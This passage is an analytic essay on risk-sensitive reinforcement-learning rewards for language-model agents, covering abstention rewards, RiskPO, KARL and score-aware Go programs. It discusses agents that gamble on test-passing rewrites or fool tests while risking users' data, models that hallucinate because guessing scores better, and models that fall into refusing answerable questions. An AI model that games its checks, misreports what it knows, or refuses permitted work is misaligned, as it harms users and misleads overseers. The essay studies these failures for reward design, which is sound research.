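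The paper tested it on five language models and six mathematics benchmarks. For one 7-billion-parameter model, first-attempt success rose from 26.6% under GRPO to 28.6%, and pass@32 rose from 45.3% to 48.3%. For a smaller model, first-attempt success barely changed (21.4% to 21.3%), while pass@32 rose from 37.5% to 42.0%.

The researchers also sampled 1,024 answers per problem to see where the larger model had changed. About 8% of the problems went from never solved under GRPO to solved up to 40% of the time, while 3% changed in the opposite direction. Another 3% went from always solved to sometimes missed, and only 1% did the reverse. The model improved on hard problems but made some new mistakes on easy ones, as we would expect when training weight moves between them.

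Seeking risk helps the questions where the model does worst because h is a function of p here, and the risk-seeking version of h flattens as p rises. A flattening curve has a higher average when success is spread evenly over tasks. The risk-averse version steepens as p rises, so its average is higher when success is uneven.

### Two tasks

An example with two tasks, whose results are independent, shows how far the criteria disagree. One agent passes the tasks with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another passes each with probability 0.5.

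| Criterion | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average arcsin√p | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Average ln p | −1.204 | −0.693 |
| Average risk-seeking exponential, β = 2 | 0.601 | 0.717 |
| Average risk-averse exponential, β = 2 | 0.399 | 0.283 |
| CVaR of the total at the 25% level | 0.64 | 0 |
| Lower of the two probabilities | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The CVaR row comes from the distribution of the total. The uneven agent fails both tasks with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and passes exactly one with probability 0.82. Its worst quarter of cases consists of the 9% with no passes and another 16% with one pass, so its CVaR, the average over that quarter, is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The even agent fails both tasks with probability 0.25, so its worst quarter contains no passes and its CVaR is 0.

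Applying CVaR to the total number of passes favors agents whose total is predictable, and an agent can make its total more predictable by specializing. With two tasks, an agent that always passes one and never passes the other has a total of 1 every time, so its CVaR is 1. An agent that passes each task 70% of the time averages 1.4 passes, but its CVaR is only 0.64. Risk aversion about the total can therefore lead an agent to give up on one task entirely, even though its score under the average of ln p would then be minus infinity.

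### Bundles of questions

Ren and colleagues apply a risk measure to the total score across several questions. In their method, RiskPO, the model writes ten answers to each of five questions. RiskPO then shuffles the answers into ten bundles, each with one answer per question, and adds up the marks in each bundle to get a total from 0 to 5.

The objective, which they call mixed value-at-risk, gives the worst 20% of totals one and a half times the normal weight and leaves out the best 20%. In symbols it is

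(1 + ω) · ∫₀^α q(u) du + ∫_α^b q(u) du,

where q(u) is the total at quantile u, and the main experiments use α = 0.2, b = 0.8 and ω = 0.5. Suppose the 20% quantile is 2 passes and the 80% quantile is 4. Every answer in a bundle with 4 or 5 passes then gets a weight of 0. The weight is −1 for a total of 3, −2 for 2, −3.5 for 1 and −5 for 0. A wrong answer in a good bundle can do better than a correct answer in a bad one, but over many shuffles a correct answer never does worse on average, because it always adds one to its bundle's total.

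Bundling brings the rewards closer to the continuous distribution that the theorem behind these weights assumes, but they remain discrete. A total of five pass/fail marks has only six possible values, compared with two for a single mark.

A bigger problem with interpreting RiskPO as risk-averse is that its objective draws the questions in each bundle at random. The model then passes each question in the bundle independently with probability p̄, its average success probability over all questions. The total score has a binomial distribution that depends only on p̄, so every law-invariant, monotone measure of it ranks models by average success, as expected reward does. In the two-task example, if the bundle is two random draws from the pair, both agents have a 25% chance of failing twice, and both have a CVaR of 0. CVaR of the total favours the uneven agent only when every bundle contains both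 tasks.

RiskPO nevertheless did well in experiments. On six hard mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RiskPO averaged 46.65%, compared with 40.41% for GRPO and 43.87% for DAPO, the best of the other methods. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, and RiskPO's lead over DAPO was one question on one and two on the other. On easier problems, RiskPO averaged 68.25%, GRPO 66.55% and DAPO 67.75%. RiskPO's score on these easier problems depended on the number of questions per bundle. It averaged 65.80% with one question, which is below GRPO, and 66.65% with ten.

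Ren and colleagues attribute the gains to more weight on hard questions and to slower loss of variety in the model's answers. GRPO learns nothing from a question if all ten answers are wrong, but RiskPO still gives those answers non-zero weights from their bundles. If the model has no chance of solving the question, however, these updates average out to zero, because the weights depend only on the model's results on the other questions. The updates may still help by keeping the model's answers varied. RiskPO also differs from GRPO in details such as how it corrects for answer length, so the benchmark gains are weak evidence that risk aversion was responsible.

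The training curves are also puzzling. RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same average reward, but RiskPO was clearly ahead on measures of the lower tail. If rewards were totaled over freshly drawn random questions, equal averages would imply equal tails.

Ren and colleagues also tried a risk-seeking version of their objective, which reached about 54% on one benchmark, against 56% for the risk-averse version. This doesn't directly conflict with the paper that recommends risk-seeking training, because the two papers measure risk on different outcomes. One uses the total for a bundle and the other uses the mark on a single question, so "risk-averse" means something different in each.

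### Unknown conditions

Risk measures can do more to curb gambling when something unknown affects many tasks at once. Suppose an agent has 100 similar tasks and two methods. The first is a trick that passes every task if the test machine has a certain setting and fails every task otherwise. The machine has that setting with probability 60%. The second method passes each task with probability 50%, independently. The trick is more likely to pass any single task, but the CVaR of the total number of passes at the 5% level is 0 for the trick and about 40 for the second method.

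A risk-averse developer can therefore get an agent that accepts a lower chance of passing each task. The theorem still holds, because it covers a single pass/fail reward and the outcome here is a total with 101 possible values. The developer could also apply CVaR directly to p(c). The trick has p(c) = 1 under one setting and 0 under the other, so its CVaR at the 5% level is 0, while the other method has p(c) = 0.5 under both and so a CVaR of 0.5. Either way, training has to include both settings. If every training machine has the setting the trick relies on, the trick always passes and the marks show no sign of the risk.

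The closest published method for language models takes the worst case over groups of questions. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets up a game between the model and an opponent. The model is trained to reduce a weighted average of its losses on the groups, and the opponent shifts the weights towards groups with high recent losses. One version of the game gives a soft worst case with the same mathematical form as exponential utility, with group losses in place of random outcomes.

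They trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 problems. Pass@8 was 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% higher than with GRPO, in relative terms. However, they grouped questions by difficulty, measured by how often the model had recently solved each one, so a question changes groups as the model improves. The loss is also GRPO's training loss plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The results show that this kind of reweighting can speed up learning, but the experiments didn't test whether it protects against an unknown test machine.

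### A hundred repair jobs

On a single job such as the repair, every increasing h still ranks the rewrite above the honest return, and functions that favour hard questions push the agent towards it more strongly. At p = 0.05, GRPO's function gives the gradient of the rewrite's success probability 4.6 times as much weight as expected reward does, and ln p gives it 20 times as much. The extra weight may help the agent discover a sound fix if it still can. If there is no sound fix, the extra weight trains the agent to produce better rewrites or to fool the tests.

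Applying a risk measure to the total reward across many tasks doesn't curb gambling either. Suppose 100 owners bring in similar broken programs, and the results are independent. If the agent raises its chance of passing on one job and leaves its chances on the others unchanged, the new total stochastically dominates the old one, so no law-invariant, monotone risk measure scores it lower. If the agent uses the same strategy on all 100 jobs, the total has a binomial distribution, and strategies again rank by p, the chance of passing each job.

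On a single job, CVaR at the 5% level rates a rewrite and an honest return equally, but repetition breaks the tie. A hundred rewrites produce five passes on average, and 1.14 on average in the worst 5% of cases. A hundred honest returns still score 0, so the agent now strictly prefers the rewrites. The rewrites have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of corrupting at least one owner's data, but corrupted data adds 0 to the total, just as an honest return does.

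The same is true when the chance of passing, p(c), depends on unknown conditions c. The honest return has p(c) = 0 under all of them, and no strategy can have a lower chance of passing.

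## Adding a third outcome for declining to answer

Under pass/fail grading, an honest return loses to a gamble because the grader gives it the same mark as a botched repair. The smallest remedy is to give it a separate mark between pass and fail. An agent can then prefer that certain middle result to a gamble between passing and failing, and its attitude to risk affects how good the odds must be before it gambles. Most research on this concerns language models that answer questions, where the honest return is saying "I don't know" and is called abstention.

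### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

A language model that doesn't know a fact will often make one up, which is called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pass/fail grading helps hallucination persist. They asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

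If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a model with no information about the date should still guess. A random date has one chance in 365 of being right, so it earns about 0.003 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The same reasoning applies however uncertain it is which answer the grader will accept. Some answer earns 1 and no abstention does, so at least one answer has a positive expected mark and abstaining is never optimal. This is the two-outcome theorem with abstention at p = 0. Adding a search engine doesn't change the argument, because the model should still guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

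Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes the tests or doesn't. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing made-up facts. On almost all of these benchmarks, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

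### The price of a wrong answer

Some school exams discourage guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. The same rule for a language model is

+1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, −λ for a wrong answer.

(Here λ is the price of an error, not the weight on variance that it stood for earlier.) An answer that is right with probability p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above 0, the mark for abstaining, when

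p > λ/(1 + λ).

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, credit this threshold to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. At λ = 1 the agent answers when it is more than 50% confident, and at λ = 9 when it is more than 90% confident. At λ = 0 the reward is ordinary pass/fail and the threshold is zero.

A developer can also start from a threshold t and set λ = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state both numbers in the instructions for each question, so that the model knows how cautious to be. (For t = 75% the penalty is 3, which the paper misprints as 2.)

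In the repair job, the rewrite now earns 0.05 − 0.95λ on average. This is negative once λ exceeds 1/19, or about 0.053, so even a small penalty makes the agent hand the program back. A sound fix that works 97% of the time remains worth trying until λ reaches about 32. Deleting the program now incurs the penalty λ, so the agent no longer has a reason to treat it as equivalent to an honest return. The third outcome therefore curbs gambling without any risk measure, even in an agent that only maximizes its average mark.

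### What risk aversion adds

With a third outcome, different risk measures can rank answering and abstaining differently, because neither choice dominates the other. Abstaining is more likely to earn a mark above −λ, while answering is more likely to earn a mark above 0.

With three marks, a utility function can also be nonlinear. If we rescale it so that a wrong answer has utility 0 and a right answer has utility 1, the expected utility of answering is p, the probability of being right. The agent answers when p exceeds the utility of abstaining, which is λ/(1 + λ) for a risk-neutral agent and higher for a risk-averse one.

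With exponential utility, answering scores above 0 when p·e^(−β) + (1 − p)·e^(βλ) is less than 1. Solving for p gives

p > (e^(βλ) − 1) / (e^(βλ) − e^(−β)).

At λ = 1 and β = 1, the threshold is 73%.

With CVaR, suppose first that the answer is wrong in more than a fraction α of cases. The worst fraction α then contains only wrong answers, and the score is −λ. If wrong answers are rarer than that, the worst fraction α contains all of them plus some right ones, and the score is 1 − (1 + λ)(1 − p)/α. This is above 0 when

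p > 1 − α/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, the threshold is 1 − α/2. The table gives the confidence an agent needs before it answers.

| Criterion | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Distortion with g(p) = p² | 70.7% | 86.6% | 94.9% |
| Exponential utility, β = 1 | 73.1% | 96.8% | 99.99% |
| CVaR at the 20% level | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| CVaR at the 5% level | 97.5% | 98.75% | 99.5% |

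With a third outcome, risk aversion therefore curbs gambling as people hoped it would for pass/fail rewards, but a developer can get the same behaviour by raising λ. An agent that maximizes CVaR at the 20% level with λ = 1 answers above 90% confidence, and so does a risk-neutral agent with λ = 9. An agent with exponential utility at β = 1 and λ = 1 behaves like a risk-neutral agent with λ = e, or about 2.7. For a single question with a fixed penalty, these criteria can change only the confidence threshold below which the agent says "I don't know". Once it decides to answer, there are again only two possible marks, so it still picks the answer most likely to be right.

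Raising λ also makes training easier because it avoids CVaR's flat region, where improvements in the model don't raise the objective. The training studies below all maximize average reward and rely on the penalty to make the model cautious.

### Does training work as the arithmetic predicts?

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. They compared the three-outcome rule at λ = 1 with a pass/fail reward, using GRPO for both.

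Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, of which one is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions. Under pass/fail marks, the wrong answers and the abstentions all get −0.125. Under the three-outcome rule, the average is −0.375. The right answer gets +1.375, each abstention +0.375 and each wrong answer −0.625. An abstention gets a positive number whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which is the 50% threshold applied to a sample. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, but this doesn't change the signs.)

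The results for Llama on CRAG, when the model also had search results to read, were as follows.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Pass/fail reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-outcome rule | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The pass/fail reward nearly eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts. The three-outcome rule produced 3.7 points fewer correct answers than the pass/fail reward, but also 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Averaged over CRAG and three benchmarks that the model hadn't trained on, the reductions were 7.8 points for correct answers and 28.9 points for wrong ones.

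The model trained with the three-outcome rule also abstained mostly when it should have. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time, while the model trained on pass/fail marks was wrong on nearly all of them.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which move the threshold to 25% and 75%. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. They conclude that the neutral reward of 0 is best, but they judge this by correct answers minus wrong answers, which is what the neutral reward trains for. For a user who values an abstention at half a correct answer, the model trained with 0.5 scores slightly higher than the one trained with 0 (51.6 against 49.2).

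Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a wider sweep in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained two small models, Granite with 2 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 billion, on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability p of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2.

| Model | Abstention reward r | Confidence needed | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
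|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite | 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| Qwen | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so any of these percentages could be off by five points or more, but the direction is clear. We would also expect the zeros at r = −0.5. Each question had four options besides "I don't know", so even a blind guess is right 25% of the time, and abstaining at that setting never has a higher expected reward than guessing.

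On open-ended mathematics problems, the same method produced no abstentions. Granite had abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, and training can't reinforce something the model almost never does. Jha and colleagues therefore first taught the model to abstain by replacing a random 30% of the answers in a training set with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, this model abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. A model trained with r = −0.25 and without the extra step got 66% right and 34% wrong. If both are scored with r = −0.5, the model without the extra step averages 0.32 per problem and the model with it averages −0.105, so teaching the model to abstain first made its results much worse overall.

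### When the model stops answering

Granite abstained on every question at r = 0.3, and other researchers have seen a model do the same at r = 0. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models as Wei and colleagues, but on 19,200 questions from a different dataset, Natural Questions. With the smallest batches, Llama soon abstained on every question. Every attempt in a group then gets the same mark, so learning stops.

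Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to the mix of attempts early in training. Most of the groups that affect how often the model learns to abstain contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores above the average in such a group, so the model learns to abstain more often and begins to do so even on questions it could have answered.

Che and colleagues explain mathematically why the model then gets stuck. Let a be the probability that the model answers. The reward changes the model's inclination to answer at a rate proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at a = 0.001. A model that almost never answers therefore hardly learns from the few answers it still gives. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, but this does little to restore answering because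 its effect is also proportional to a(1 − a).

In their analysis, collapse requires that answering everything scores worse on average than abstaining, that abstaining is a separate choice, and that the questions share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer. If every question had its own setting, each would end up on the correct side of the threshold (or very near it). Because the mechanism is shared, losses on hard questions also make the model abstain on easy ones. Meanwhile, average reward rises towards 0, so a developer who watches only the reward curve will think that training is going well.

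They tested this on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, using a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. The model could still answer them correctly 94% to 97% of the time when forced to respond. In a control run that differed only in having no rewards for the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but began again after more than 6,000. The evidence is strong for this set-up, in which the model's first token was a forced choice between answering and refusing, but they didn't test refusals in free text.

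The condition about average scores fits the medical results well. Without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of questions right and 53.2% wrong, for an average score of −0.06. It rarely abstained when r was below that average and abstained on most questions when r was above it. Qwen averaged 0.35, which is higher than every value of r in the sweep, and it never abstained on more than 41% of questions. The condition also fits the results in KARL, since Llama got 38.7% of Natural Questions right and 55.3% wrong before training. The model started with more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG with search results, where it didn't collapse.

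KARL's remedy is to make the reward depend on the whole group of attempts. Abstentions get −1, the same as wrong answers, if at least one attempt is right, and +1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use an ordinary pass/fail reward so that the model builds up its knowledge before it learns caution. If all of them do, the model stops abstaining and never starts again.

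The last column of the table is the average mark at λ = 1.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −0.17 |
| Llama, pass/fail | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 0.13 |
| Llama, three-outcome rule | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 0.23 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 0.26 |
| Qwen, none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −0.22 |
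| Qwen, pass/fail | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −0.26 |
| Qwen, three-outcome rule | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 0.07 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 0.02 |

KARL keeps more correct answers than the plain rule, but its average mark is only slightly higher for Llama and is slightly lower for Qwen. Gao and colleagues use a reliability score from earlier work. KARL does much better than the plain rule on this measure because the score heavily penalizes frequent abstention.

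KARL also lowers the confidence above which answering earns more reward on average than abstaining. If the model gets a question right only 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts still has a 57% chance of including at least one right answer, in which case every abstention in the group gets −1. I estimate that a model that nearly always answers would learn to abstain only on questions it gets right less than about a fifth of the time.

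Che and colleagues go further and remove the option to abstain during training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence c. It earns 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, the developer picks a threshold and withholds any answer with confidence below it.

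Used alone, the confidence score can reward bad answers. A model with accurate confidence scores 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.76 at p = 0.4 and 0.91 at p = 0.1, so it could gain by getting hard questions wrong more reliably. Adding a reward for correct answers, with a weight above 1, removes this incentive. With a weight of 2, the small model went from answering 47% of questions to answering about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, the confidence came from a separate readout of the model's internal state, so it isn't clear that a model would learn to state its confidence in words equally well.

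### Choosing λ

A fixed penalty λ suits only one attitude to errors. A wrong answer does almost no harm in a pub quiz but may kill someone if it is a dose of medicine. Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user. They also concede that three outcomes don't distinguish among errors, so a harmless failed repair and one that corrupts the data would both receive the same penalty, λ.

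If the prompt states the threshold, a single model could in principle serve everyone. Earlier researchers tried to train such a model, but it behaved the same whatever threshold they gave it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's mark is −1 when λ = 1, and its normalized weight is −2.65. When λ = 9, the mark is −9, but the standard deviation is also nine times as large, so the weight is still −2.65. The weights depend on λ only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

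Che and colleagues reach the same conclusion for models that seldom answer. Whatever λ the developer chooses, the model learns as if λ were 1, so its confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%. A developer who sets λ = 4.5 wants answers only above 82% confidence, but the method would encourage the model to answer at 60%.

He and colleagues subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, a few questions dominate training at high thresholds, where the penalty t/(1 − t) is very large. They therefore multiply all three marks by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the threshold unchanged, and gradually raise b from 0 to 1. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with a different threshold in each prompt, and tested it on eight benchmarks.

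As t went from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. But 81% is well short of the 90% specified in the prompt. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, so answers with 81% accuracy earn about 0.81 − 9 × 0.19 = −0.9 on average, and the model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A large λ therefore doesn't guarantee a correspondingly careful model, because the model's confidence also has to be accurate.

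### Counting "I don't know" as a pass

A developer can also reward abstention without adding a third reward value. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. A response of "I don't know" doesn't contradict any of the documents, so it receives a 1.

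This is still a pass/fail reward, so every monotone, law-invariant risk measure still ranks strategies by their chance of passing, but abstaining now has p = 1 instead of p = 0. In the repair job, the honest return would rank above the rewrite, but also above the sound fix that works 97% of the time. An agent that maximized this reward alone would hand back every program it wasn't certain to repair.

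Something outside the reward therefore has to keep the model answering. Chen and colleagues rely partly on a KL penalty, which favours responses the starting model was likely to give. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% and abstains 10%. If training removes only the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of right answers to abstentions the same, the model will be right 75% of the time and abstain 25%.

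This works only if the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it can't, the KL penalty is too weak to prevent abstention. For a model that initially abstains one time in a thousand, the penalty for always abstaining is the KL coefficient times ln 1,000, or about 0.007 with their coefficient of 0.001. A model that is right 95% of the time would gain 0.05 in reward by abstaining, which is more than the penalty, so it should abstain. It should answer only when it is more than about 99.3% confident.

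The model they trained was much less cautious than that. On short factual questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and it kept its accuracy when told to make its best guess. Training probably ended long before the model reached the optimum for its reward. Chen and colleagues stopped training if performance fell by more than 10% on any of ten general benchmarks, including instruction following and coding, and a model that refused ordinary requests would fail several of these.

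The training prompts probably also helped. They came from real conversations, and many called for long responses, where a model can pass by leaving out low-confidence claims. After training, the model's long responses contained nearly as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones.

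## Measuring risk on graded quality and damage

A separate mark for abstaining stops the agent from treating an honest return as a failure, but every failed repair still gets the same mark, whether or not the owner's data survives. A risk measure can account for the damage only if the outcome variable records it.

### The repair job in the owner's values

On the owner's values, the rewrite is worth 3 on average and the honest return 2, so an agent that maximizes average value gambles.

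The worst 5% of the rewrite's cases are the 1% in which it corrupts the data and another 4% in which it fails harmlessly. CVaR at the 5% level is therefore (0.01 × (−200) + 0.04 × 0)/0.05 = −40. The table also includes the sound fix that works 97% of the time, assuming its failures are harmless.

| Criterion applied to the owner's values | Honest return | Rewrite | Sound fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 3 | 97 |
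| CVaR at the 50% level | 2 | −4 | 94 |
| CVaR at the 5% level | 2 | −40 | 40 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.01 | 2 | −3.2 | 95.0 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.01 | 2 | −5.9 | 94.1 |

All the risk-averse criteria now rank the honest return above the rewrite and the sound fix above both. They can rank the honest return above the rewrite because neither option dominates the other. The rewrite is more likely to be worth over 50, but the honest return is more likely to be worth over 0.

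Very little risk aversion is enough to make the agent reject the rewrite, since honestly handing the program back has a higher CVaR at every level below 99%. Too much risk aversion makes the agent turn down useful repairs as well. Suppose a repair works 90% of the time and otherwise fails harmlessly. At the 5% level its CVaR is 0, so the agent hands the program back and gives up an average value of 90. At the 50% level its CVaR is 80, so the agent attempts the repair but still rejects the rewrite.

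### What the outcome variable has to distinguish

The outcome variable must distinguish the result of the cautious act from the gamble's failures, and those failures from one another. To illustrate both requirements, suppose the agent can also try the rewrite on a spare copy of the program, where it works just as rarely but can't corrupt anything. The table gives CVaR at the 5% level.

| Scoring | Honest return | Rewrite on a copy | Rewrite on the original |
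|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1, everything else 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass 100, honest return 2, all failures 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass 100, corrupted data −200, everything else 0 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| The owner's values | 2 | 0 | −40 |

Only the owner's values give the full ranking. With the second scoring, the agent hands the program back, but if it had to attempt a repair, it would have no reason to work on the copy. With the third, it protects the data but is indifferent between admitting that it couldn't fix the program and silently returning one that is probably still broken.

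### Winning at Go, and winning by how much

Researchers have used both pass/fail and graded outcomes to train programs that play the board game Go. White receives a bonus, usually 7.5 points, for moving second, and the player with the higher final score wins. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors, which reached superhuman strength, used a reward that depends only on who wins.

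Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, report that programs that maximize their chance of winning choose inferior moves when they are ahead, often win by a small margin, and play badly in handicap games, where one side starts with a large advantage. In a follow-up, also titled *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) explain that this happens because, when the chance of winning is close to 0 or 1, it hardly differs between a good move and one that throws points away.

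They model the chance of winning as

1 / (1 + exp(−b(a + x))),

where a is the player's expected lead, x is any bonus points and b measures how settled the game is. Take b = 0.5. A player who leads by 20 points wins 99.995% of the time, and giving away 5 of those points lowers this to 99.945%. In an even game, the same 5 points would lower the chance from 50% to 7.6%. A program 20 points behind has the same difficulty, because all its moves seem almost equally hopeless.

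This is an S-shaped success curve centred on a lead of zero, so a player who wants only to win should avoid spread when ahead and seek it when behind. Wu (2020) remarks in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that strong players of many strategy games do this, preferring simple positions when winning and complicated ones when losing, but he doesn't measure it.

A program rewarded for its average margin would choose a 10% chance of winning by 60 points, with a loss by 1 point otherwise, over a certain win by half a point, because the gamble's average margin is 5.1 points. Morandin and colleagues therefore keep the chance of winning as the goal, but their program, SAI, evaluates moves as if the opponent had extra points when SAI is ahead, or as if SAI had them when it is behind. This brings the evaluated game closer to even, so points affect its choice of move again. A full shift makes every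 position look even, while a more moderate version averages the evaluations over all shifts from none to full.

*SAI* (2019) reports how three strong networks played on a small 9×9 board with these settings. The figures below are for the networks' games as White, and the margins cover only the games they won.

| Shift towards an even game | Wins against an equal | Margin | Wins against a weaker program | Margin |
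|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 57.3% | 13.6 | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| Moderate, only when ahead | 60.8% | 18.8 | 95.5% | 23.5 |
| Full | 43.8% | 15.5 | 80.8% | 31.2 |

The moderate shift more than doubled the margin against a weaker opponent and reduced wins only slightly, but gaining extra points against an equal opponent meant winning a good many fewer games.

The researchers also tested for inferior moves. AlphaGo isn't public, so they used Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Two strong amateurs, who didn't know which program had played, rated 20 games won by Leela Zero and 20 won by SAI with the moderate shift, all against the same weak opponent. Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The raters found no inferior moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. These were two different programs, so the shift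 may not account for the whole difference.

The evidence about playing from behind is weaker. In one severe handicap setting, two of the three networks had won less than 5% of their games, and playing as if the game were closer to even raised their win rates to 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network didn't improve, and the effect was inconsistent in milder settings.

Professional commentators reported slack moves in AlphaGo's published games, and *SAI* (2019) calls this common knowledge among Go players. In a match against Oh Chimin, an amateur of professional strength, SAI played only for the win in the first game and won by 2.5 points. It then won with handicaps of 2 and 4 points, and won one of two games with a handicap of 6, so it had probably also given up points in the first game.

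### KataGo's utility for points

Wu's program KataGo adds a term for the margin to the utility of winning. If x is the final margin, the program maximizes the average of

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/w).

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, w is the width of the board and x₀ is the margin the program expects at the start of each search. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that.

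On a full-sized board (w = 19) with c = 0.4, finishing 5 points above expectation adds about 0.066. Because a win is worth 2 more than a loss, this equals the gain from raising the chance of winning by 3.3 percentage points. Going from 40 to 45 points above expectation adds only as much as a 0.6 percentage point increase. The second term always lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so even the narrowest win scores higher than any loss.

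Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. He chose a curve that flattens so that the program would play for simple, likely gains without trying for unlikely large ones or avoiding unlikely large losses. That suits Go, where a crushing defeat counts the same as a narrow one. The curve would suit damage poorly, because it treats a disaster as little worse than a moderate loss.

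Wu didn't test how the term affects play, but he did train a version of the network that didn't learn to predict the score or who would own each point on the board. Without those predictions, the full program would have needed about 1.65 times as much training. A map of ownership shows which area the network misjudged, which can't be learned from the loss alone. Graded information can therefore help an agent learn even if its goal is only to win.

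### A maze with a toll

The Go programs take margins into account, but they aren't cautious. The Guarded Maze of Greenberg and colleagues is a better example of caution. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where, 20% of the time, a guard takes a random number of points, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The long route avoids the zone.

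The average payment is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, so the short route has the higher average if the detour takes more than 6.4 extra steps, as it does in their maze. CVaR at the 5% level averages the worst twentieth of payments. The chance of paying more than c is 0.2 · e^(−c/32), which equals 5% at c = 32 · ln 4, or about 44. Exponential payments above this level exceed it by 32 on average, so the worst twentieth averages about 76 points. The long route loses at most 32 points in steps, so it has the better CVaR.

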